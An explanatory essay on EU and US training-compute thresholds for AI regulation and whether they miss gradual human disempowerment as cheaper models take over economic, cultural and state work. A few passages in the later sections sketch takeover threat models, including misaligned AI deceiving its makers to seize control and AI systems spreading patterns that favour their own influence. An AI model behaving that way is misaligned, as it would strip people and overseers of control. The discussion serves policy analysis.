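# Training-Compute Thresholds and the Gradual Loss of Human Influence Through AI Deployment

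## Training compute and the legal thresholds set on it

Several governments decide which AI models to examine most closely by how much computation was used to train them. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Companies whose models exceed it must meet additional requirements to test them, assess their risks and report incidents to regulators. California and New York have set thresholds ten times higher in state law. These rules mostly address the dangers of a single very capable model. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission gives as examples help with chemical or biological weapons, trouble controlling models that act on their own, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

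Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Writers on the subject fear it could happen as employers, banks, broadcasters and ministries, one after another, hand ordinary work and decisions to AI systems. Many of those systems may be cheap and may run on models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. If so, a rule based on training compute would miss the process entirely. This objection combines premises about compute thresholds with premises about human influence, and it is only as strong as each of them. Testing them first requires knowing what the thresholds count and what lawmakers intended them to do.

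### Models, training and use

A model here is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern of calculation. A computer converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with the parameters by multiplying and adding, and predicts what text should follow. Training is the search for good parameter values. The computer predicts the next word in a passage, compares its prediction with the real word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words in a full training run. The values stay fixed after the developer stops training.

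Each later use of the model is a separate calculation, called inference, which does not change the parameters. A single answer takes very little compute, but the total grows with use. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the model. It does not grow with use, so a model with ten users can have the same training compute as one with a hundred million.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP measures total computation, not speed, though the abbreviation for operations per second, FLOPS, looks similar. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of these rules, illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. One A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.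 Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 A100s running at full speed.

A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications buys or builds a system, which includes the model, software that feeds it applicants' records, instructions about what to look for, and some arrangement for handling the output, such as a screen on which a loan officer can overrule it. Heim and Koessler count the parameters and source code as the model and everything beyond them as the system, though they admit that no common definition exists. The distinction matters legally because different people are responsible for each part. In the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, *Article 3* defines a provider as someone who develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name, and a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority for something other than private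 purposes. A benefits office that runs claims through purchased software is therefore a deployer, while the software firm is the provider of the system and the company that trained the underlying model is the provider of the model.

Only that last company has to consider the 10^25 threshold. The threshold rules don't apply to the bank or the benefits office, although the Act has separate requirements for uses that the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists as high-risk, including credit scoring.

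### Counting the operations

For language models a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error and how to adjust that parameter takes about four more.

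Take a model with 140 billion parameters, all of them active, and a training set of 12 trillion tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × (1.4 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is a hair above the European line. Real models lie on both sides of it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25.

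The formula counts only active parameters, so a model's total size is a poor guide to which side of the threshold it falls on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula with the total number of parameters in place of N, but only for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token and the two numbers are the same. Many newer models send each token through only a small part of the network. Training a model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

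Providers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. At the values the Commission assumes for the Nvidia H100 (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), ten thousand chips reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks. The Commission accepts either method and asks that the estimate be accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is wide enough that a provider near the legal threshold of 10^25 could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith for a model whose true figure is 1.1 × 10^25.

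Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities before release. This includes the main training run (pre-training), later refinement (fine-tuning), and the generation of artificial training data that is not public, including samples the developer discarded. The rule excludes safety tests and experiments that only informed the engineers. It also excludes the training of the "parent" model in distillation, a technique that trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. A developer can therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, distill it into a small one, and leave the parent's 10^26 out of the small model's total. This exclusion is probably the most consequential item in the Commission's list for anyone worried about cheap, capable systems below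 the threshold.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training. They reason that the known relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1 percent (14 percent in the largest ordinary case they know of), and that downstream firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Yet they also report that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The 1 percent figure is now out of date, because developers have put far more compute into the later stages of training since "reasoning" models arrived in late 2024. Even so, a good deal of what makes a model capable can require few FLOP.

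### The European rule

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers in the lower tier must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The upper tier is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

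Legally, whether a model belongs to the upper tier depends on its capabilities. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded for "the most advanced" general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs to the tier if it has such capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent in capabilities or impact. The criteria for designation include the number of users. A model whose cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities until someone shows otherwise.

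A model below the 10^25 threshold can therefore belong to the upper tier in principle. In practice, classification depends almost entirely on the threshold. The Commission notes in its guidelines that, until it adopts further benchmarks, only compute thresholds oblige a provider to notify it. The two parts of the rule also fit together awkwardly. "Most advanced" is a moving standard, which the Commission says refers to no fixed level of capability, while the threshold stays at 10^25 until somebody changes it.

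A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold, or that learns it will, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. Under *Article 52*, the provider may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. Evidence can include achieved or forecast benchmark scores and details of the model's design, and the natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof of its absence. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments,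 the model leaves the systemic-risk tier, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Four duties follow for models that stay. Under *Article 55* the provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including those that stem from the model's use;
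- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The second duty is broader than the rest because it also covers use, but it still falls on the provider and applies to each model separately.

These obligations began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it can demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and issue fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to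 comply.

The Commission describes technical dialogue with companies as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers in reserve. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including compute figures.

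### The American lines

American rules set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies training models above that threshold to notify the federal government of planned training, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of adversarial tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then wrote the same threshold into state law and added a condition on the developer's revenue.

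| Measure | Training line | Revenue condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (federal) | More than 10^26 operations | None | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning included | Fullest duties only above $500 million a year | Signed September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year, under amendments agreed at signing | Signed December 2025; effective date 1 January 2027 |

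The revenue condition exempts small laboratories and universities. Revenue is also a weak indicator of how much a developer's models are used, since AI companies earn much of their money by selling access to them. But the condition does not distinguish a company whose customers use its models to draft emails from one whose customers use them to decide who gets a pension.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

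Training compute is attractive as a measure largely for practical reasons. A developer knows roughly how much computation a run will take before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before its release. The amount is also easy to calculate from figures the developer already holds. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model. They also think the measure is hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to escape the rule will usually end up with a weaker model. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also exempts small firms.

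Legal thresholds on training compute make sense only if compute is connected to danger. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as the computation spent on training rises. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and Heim and Koessler give two reasons why greater capability means greater risk. First, many abilities have harmful uses, such as automated hacking. Second, people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so more is at stake when those models fail.

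That second reason links training compute indirectly to how much society depends on a model. The link is a tendency that holds as long as institutions adopt the most capable models, and it weakens if a bank or a ministry finds that a much cheaper model is good enough.

Heim and Koessler call training compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, so any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They therefore argue that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter, which brings certain models to a regulator's notice and makes their developers spend money on understanding the risks. The final choice of safeguards should depend on better evidence, such as tests of the model's capabilities. They also say that in a complete body of AI law, most requirements should not depend on training compute.

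A compute threshold used as an initial filter decides who must report, test or submit to examination. A measure of risk would have to rise and fall with the risk itself. Heim and Koessler defend 10^25 as a filter and do not claim that it measures risk, so showing that it fails to measure harm does not refute them. They replied in much this way to the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds soon become obsolete. An effective criticism has to show that the filter misses models that matter and that no other rule catches them afterwards. Heim and Koessler leave room for such a criticism. They suggest that regulators could combine training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, but they do not think user numbers can serve as an initial filter, because those are unknown before deployment.

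### How many models the line catches

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. Its researchers searched recent releases from companies with enough hardware, top scorers on public benchmarks, and the most popular downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They counted variants of the same base model as one model. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but the researchers could not rule them out.

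The count is uncertain, because only nine of the 33 estimates carry Epoch's "high-precision" label and ten are "speculative". Most developers no longer publish the size of their models or training sets, so in many cases Epoch's researchers worked backwards from test scores, estimating how much computation a model of known efficiency would have needed to do as well. When they checked this method on models whose true figures they knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold, as it did with Qwen-2.5 72B, which the method put at 1.5 × 10^25 although the true figure is below the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't reliably say which models the European rule covers, and regulators depend on what providers tell them.

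Forecasts show a steep rise in the number of models above the compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It projects that each year will add more models than the year before. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 figure ranges from 10 in the cautious scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

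GovAI's researchers also tested a moving threshold, and found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a rule would fit the Act's phrase "most advanced" far better than any fixed number. But a provider would have to know the size of its competitors' largest run, and companies now keep such figures private.

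### The dispute over updating 10^25

Training compute has grown quickly past the threshold, which once covered only frontier models and now also covers models well behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's estimate. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times as much.

By the summer of 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, because Article 51 of the AI Act lets it do so by delegated act, a form of secondary law, when technical developments make that necessary. In February 2026, *EU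 Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of additional models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

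The EU legislature could also have changed the threshold in July, when it amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package meant to simplify the rules. The consolidated text of 27 July, which incorporates those amendments, still has 10^25. The European Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

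Heim and Koessler give reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, so the right direction is less obvious than the campaign to raise it suggests. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the concern is a fixed level of capability. The reasons to raise it are that experience may show models just above it to be harmless, and that falling costs bring ever smaller firms within its scope. The case for raising it is strong under the Act's own definition, because the upper tier is meant for the most advanced models and a threshold of 10^25 no longer identifies them.

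Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission raised the European threshold to that level, the American figure, the other 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would fall below it, even though their capabilities and users would be the same.

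## How people could lose influence through ordinary AI deployment

If gradual disempowerment happens, it will happen after training, as organisations decide what work to give finished models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest version of this worry, starting from the observation that people influence large institutions partly by being useful to them. An employer who needs staff has to offer pay and conditions they will accept. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep most of them cooperative. Nobody designed this dependence on people as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because no large society has ever run without human labour.

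In outline, the argument goes:

1. Large social systems such as markets and states at present produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line through explicit acts, such as voting and buying, and also simply because the systems need their labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may produce those results more efficiently than people did.
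4. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
5. The combined loss may become irreversible in practice and leave people unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

Most readers will accept that people influence institutions today by voting, buying and working. The argument depends more on the forecasts that losses of this influence will compound and become permanent, which have much less evidence behind them.

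The argument requires no sudden jump in capability and no AI system that seeks power, but it does require very capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to come from machines that outcompete people in almost every social function, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship. Software that only does a narrow task well, such as sorting invoices, would fall far short of this. Their paper does not show that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could take over enough of these functions, since a process made of many small steps may still need large models at each step. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" here means slower than an overnight takeover, and that the process might take only a few years.

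### Wages and spending

People could lose economic influence if the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay, falls. Workers can bargain or quit, and their spending shapes what companies produce. If AI does the work instead, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies start producing for wealthy owners, governments, other companies and perhaps eventually AI systems that buy things for themselves, instead of for workers.

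The American labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). That decline came before today's language models, and *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) attributes the longer fall since 1960 to globalisation, earlier automation and the rise of a few dominant firms. The decline is therefore not evidence about AI, but it does show that workers' share can fall for decades without anyone having decided that it should.

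Some economists fear that automation could cause demand to collapse. Workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners of capital do, so companies that replace workers may lose sales and then automate further to cut costs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, takes this possibility seriously because the owners who receive the income may already have most of what they want to buy. Voters can see a slump and punish governments for it, but *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a different risk, that people could lose influence during a boom if it served somebody else.

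In standard models of automation, labour's share of income falls to zero once machines can do everything people can, according to Philip Trammell in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that it will stay well above zero, because people value some things for being made or provided by a person, and want them more as they get richer. He points out that Starbucks automated its cafes, decided this was a mistake, and hired more baristas. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, telling bidders that an art print was the only copy raised its value by 44 percent if a human had made it and by 21 percent if AI had. But Imas accepts that the labour share may shrink, and he thinks his argument works best for rich countries.

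Even a weak taste for human work could in principle have a large effect. Trammell considers people who value K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work according to

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machines can give these people ten times as much satisfaction as human work can. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. If L stays at 1 while machines multiply and K rises, the share of all spending that goes to human work grows from 9 percent at K = 1 to 52 percent at K = 5. It reaches nearly 99 percent at K = 10, because by then people have almost all the machine-made goods they could want.

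Trammell doubts that the real economy will behave this way. Land and natural resources will also stay scarce and take a share of spending. Armies and litigants compete with rivals, so they can keep buying machines long after a consumer would have stopped. And time spent at a concert is time not spent on machine-made entertainment, which may by then be far better. These seem good reasons to expect a low labour share if machines ever become that capable, though they are no guide to when that would be.

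### Relative and absolute disempowerment

A falling labour share need not make workers poorer. Trammell thinks wages may well rise even as their share of income approaches zero, and *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would raise average American wages while lowering the labour share. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking part of what happens but may live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their own basic needs or protect themselves.

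Suppose that in a hypothetical economy, human-run businesses start at 95 percent of the total and grow by 3 percent a year, while AI-run businesses start at 5 percent and grow by 20 percent a year. After forty years, the human part has more than tripled in size but is only 4 percent of the economy. The human share also shrinks in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a theoretical study in which AI systems accumulate physical capital alongside people. The AI systems respect human property throughout, but the human share of the economy still gradually vanishes.

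That result depends on AI systems owning capital, and Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, sees no reason why competition should lead to that. An owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. If AI systems earn no wages, all income from capital goes to people, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Davidson concludes that the economic argument points towards extreme inequality among people but does not show that humanity as a whole loses control.

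Kulveit responds to economists more generally in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do.) He argues that economic models build in assumptions that held in a human economy but may fail in an automated one. Property rights are one example, because ownership is usually an entry in a database that a state or company runs, and it lasts only as long as somebody with power enforces it. He makes a similar point about comparative advantage, the principle that even a less productive worker has something worth trading because a more productive one cannot do everything. An AI system can do more by running another copy of itself, so the wage at which a human remains worth hiring may fall to the cost of that copy, far below what anyone can live on.

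Kulveit's reply only partly answers Davidson's objection. If property rights fail, Kulveit still has to explain who benefits, and a government that stops protecting small shareholders may go on protecting its friends. But the reply does show that income from capital depends on the state in a way that income from a skill in demand does not. Someone who loses their savings can go back to work if somebody still wants to hire them.

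Kulveit also calculates that if an economic forecast takes ten crucial questions for granted, and the usual answer to each is 60 percent likely to be right, the probability that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on several uncertain claims all being true. Those claims are linked, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would be unfair, but a reader who accepts Kulveit's reasoning about economic forecasts should apply it to this paper too.

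### Culture

Until now, every idea and custom has needed people to spread it. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear as they died or switched to a better one. AI systems can write articles, make videos and hold conversations themselves, so a belief could spread even if it did people little good. Kulveit and colleagues fear that culture would then change in ways that people neither chose nor benefit from. Davidson thinks the point about cultural evolution is a good one.

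He is less convinced that people would lose control of culture as a result. As long as they have the money, they decide which cultural products succeed. Those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are doing well.

That correction depends on the harm being quick and easy to see, as with an addiction, so it works poorly against an idea that helps its followers for a while. A manager who believes that AI should take over every decision it can may be promoted for it, whatever the result twenty years later. Kulveit's essay on economics adds that culture partly shapes demand. Parents shape what a five-year-old wants, often without coercion, and far more capable AI systems could shape adult preferences similarly. Consumers' choices would then be a weaker check than they appear.

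### Taxes and the state

Most modern governments get much of their revenue from people's work and spending, so they have a financial reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. If most revenue came from a few AI companies instead, that reason would weaken. The usual comparison is with rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil and depend less on their citizens' consent.

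*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to taxes on AI, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and urges legislators to act while governments still have an incentive to. Its claim that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty is overstated. Saudi Arabia and Oman are rich countries that have long paid for subsidies and public jobs, but their citizens have little say in how they are governed. They are therefore fair examples of relative disempowerment, but not of absolute disempowerment. Norway fits the theory poorly. It has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it began producing oil. If so, the institutions a country has when it starts to receive AI revenue may matter more than the revenue.

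Governments also depend on people to carry out orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can leak documents or ignore cruel rules. A state that automates its police and offices has fewer people who can resist in these ways, which weakens a limit on what it can do.

*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 proposal to give AI agents a legal form like that of a company, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are the best evidence for this view, because few of them work but politicians still court them for their votes. But people can keep a formal power after losing the influence that came with it. The British monarch, for example, still approves every Act of Parliament but no longer decides what the Acts say. Pensioners also live in countries whose governments depend on other people's work, so their example does not show how voters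 would fare if governments needed hardly anyone to work.

### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues think that human influence lost in one area would lead to losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and publicity that make laws and public opinion more favorable to it, and these changes make more automation profitable. A reply that deals only with the economy, or only with voting, therefore doesn't answer the whole argument.

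Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in such scenarios runs in one direction. People slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas many people resisted earlier technological upheavals. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules on its use. Jedlička expects AI to create one bloc of people whose living depends on it and another of people it has displaced, and he sees open conflict between them as a real possibility. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger employment protection, might absorb the shock better than the United States.

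This is a serious gap in the original argument, but it weakens the claim that the process would be smooth and global more than the claim that people might lose. The machine-breakers lost after the government sent in soldiers. Screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts, and a strike has much less force when the employer can do without the strikers. Workplace resistance therefore has its best chance early, while employers still need people. Resistance through elections could succeed later, if governments still have to respect the result.

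Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. Davidson is more hopeful about timing. He thinks much of the work can wait, because a slow process lets people study it as it unfolds and use capable AI to respond. That depends on whether early steps remain reversible, since a society can watch a problem grow and still notice too late that it has dismantled the alternative.

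### Takeovers, coups and earlier versions of the idea

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if each employer or ministry acts lawfully and for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with rivals. It does not require an AI system with its own goals to deceive its makers and seize control, as in the familiar story of an AI takeover, or a small group of people to use AI to take power for itself, as in an AI-enabled coup.

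The outcomes can still look alike. Davidson suspects that the most convincing versions of the argument either assume misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. He asks how the heads of the leading states and AI companies could lose control if they had honest and capable AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that a loss of control by all of humanity, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

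An institution's AI may serve the institution and its targets instead of the person nominally in charge. Davidson also sketches a scenario that he finds more persuasive than he had expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several countries, and customers gain an advantage from systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People adopt beliefs that excuse using such systems, while those who object use less AI and fall behind. It may matter little to most citizens whether a few executives or nobody holds the remaining power.

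Paul Christiano had described a similar idea in *What failure looks like* (2019), which has a slow part and a sudden part. In the slow part, machine learning makes institutions better at whatever they can measure, so a police force might reduce reported crime without reducing crime. In the sudden part, a breakdown results from the spread of patterns in AI systems that favour their own influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* is closest to the slow part. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell later described a "production web" of automated companies that trade increasingly with one another and eventually exhaust resources that people need to survive, without any company planning it.

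In Jedlička's summary of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability weaken a society until a chain of events causes it to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could instead end with everything running smoothly, but with people no longer deciding society's direction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies both as gradual loss of control. It traces a path from generally capable AI, through displaced workers, to people who cannot afford to live, and concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen downstream, as society adopts AI.

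### What has to change for people to lose influence

"More AI" can mean several things, and the argument depends on which. Four variables need keeping apart:

- **Breadth of use** is how many people, organisations and decisions an AI system touches.
- **Substitution** is the extent to which AI does work or makes decisions in place of people, as opposed to helping them.
- **Delegated authority** is the degree to which the system's output takes effect without a person who can and does change it.
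- **Difficulty of reversal** is what it would cost, in money, time and lost skill, to give the work or the decision back to people.

Breadth of use, delegated authority and substitution for people can increase separately. A spelling checker is very widely used but has almost no authority. A newspaper may replace its translators with AI but delegate little authority to it, because an editor still rewrites whatever she dislikes. A bank's fraud filter may have the authority to freeze accounts instantly without having replaced anyone, because no employee ever watched every payment. Substitution also tends to be partial at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone.

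An imaginary benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year with fifty caseworkers, who each handle about nine files per working day. It buys a system built on a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. At first, the system recommends a decision, and a caseworker reads the file and changes the recommendation in fifteen cases out of a hundred. Then the office cuts its staff to five. Each caseworker now has about ninety files a day and changes one recommendation in a hundred. Caseworkers still sign every decision, but they have lost most of their influence over the outcomes.

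The next year the office stops requiring the signature. Decisions take effect at once, and a person looks at a file only if the claimant appeals. Ten years later, offices across the country work the same way. The old caseworkers have retired, nobody trains new ones, and officials have written rules so complicated that only the software applies them reliably.

| Stage | Breadth of use | Substitution | Delegated authority | Difficulty of reversal |
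|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises fifty caseworkers | One office | Low | Low | Low |
| Five caseworkers sign | One office | High | High | Moderate |
| Decisions take effect automatically | One office | High | Very high | Moderate |
| Ten years later | Whole country | High | Very high | High |

The model's training compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP in every row. The computer may even perform the same calculation for each claim whether the office treats the answer as advice or as the final decision.

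None of this proves that anyone is worse off. Caseworkers may change few recommendations because they are rushed or because the system has become accurate, and the office could find out which by planting errors in some files. Claimants may get faster and more consistent decisions, though they lose a person who can listen to an unusual story and make an exception. Parliament might even gain influence, since software applies the law without a caseworker's private opinions. *Who's in Charge?* similarly treats an individual's deference to AI as harmful only when it distorts their beliefs, values or actions.

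Whether the arrangement amounts to disempowerment depends heavily on the last column. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In the early years the benefits office has all of these, and it can cancel the contract and rehire its staff. After ten years a minister may still have the legal right to end automatic decisions but have no staff to make them by hand, and every other office will have built its procedures around the same software. Jedlička otherwise criticises such scenarios for moving too smoothly, but describes how sunk costs, routine and the need to coordinate with others cause this kind of lock-in, much as they did with railway gauges.

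Christiano gave a starker reason in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He said that once AI systems do most of the world's work, people will be unable to roll the changes back, because almost everyone doing the work will oppose it, and most of them will be machines. The benefits office is far from that point. Its difficulty is finding several thousand people who know how to assess a claim.

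## What AI systems below the thresholds can do and how widely they are used

Anyone can download a model trained with about as much compute as the one the imaginary benefits office bought. The claim that compute thresholds miss gradual disempowerment holds only if such models are good enough for important work and banks, ministries and broadcasters choose them when larger models are for sale. There is strong evidence that some of these models are good enough. There is much less evidence about which models organisations choose, and a good deal of it suggests they choose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

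### Where well-known models fall

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the easiest to place because their developers often publish both of the numbers in the 6ND formula. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and saw 14.8 trillion tokens in training:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

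The training compute of DeepSeek's V3 model was a third of the European threshold. A month after releasing V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes R1's benchmark results as close to those of the best models of the time. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

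Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, stayed below the threshold for its next two generations. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds about 15 trillion more tokens on top of K2. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a small model, Flash, and a large one, Pro. The formula gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
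|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion, K2's included | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
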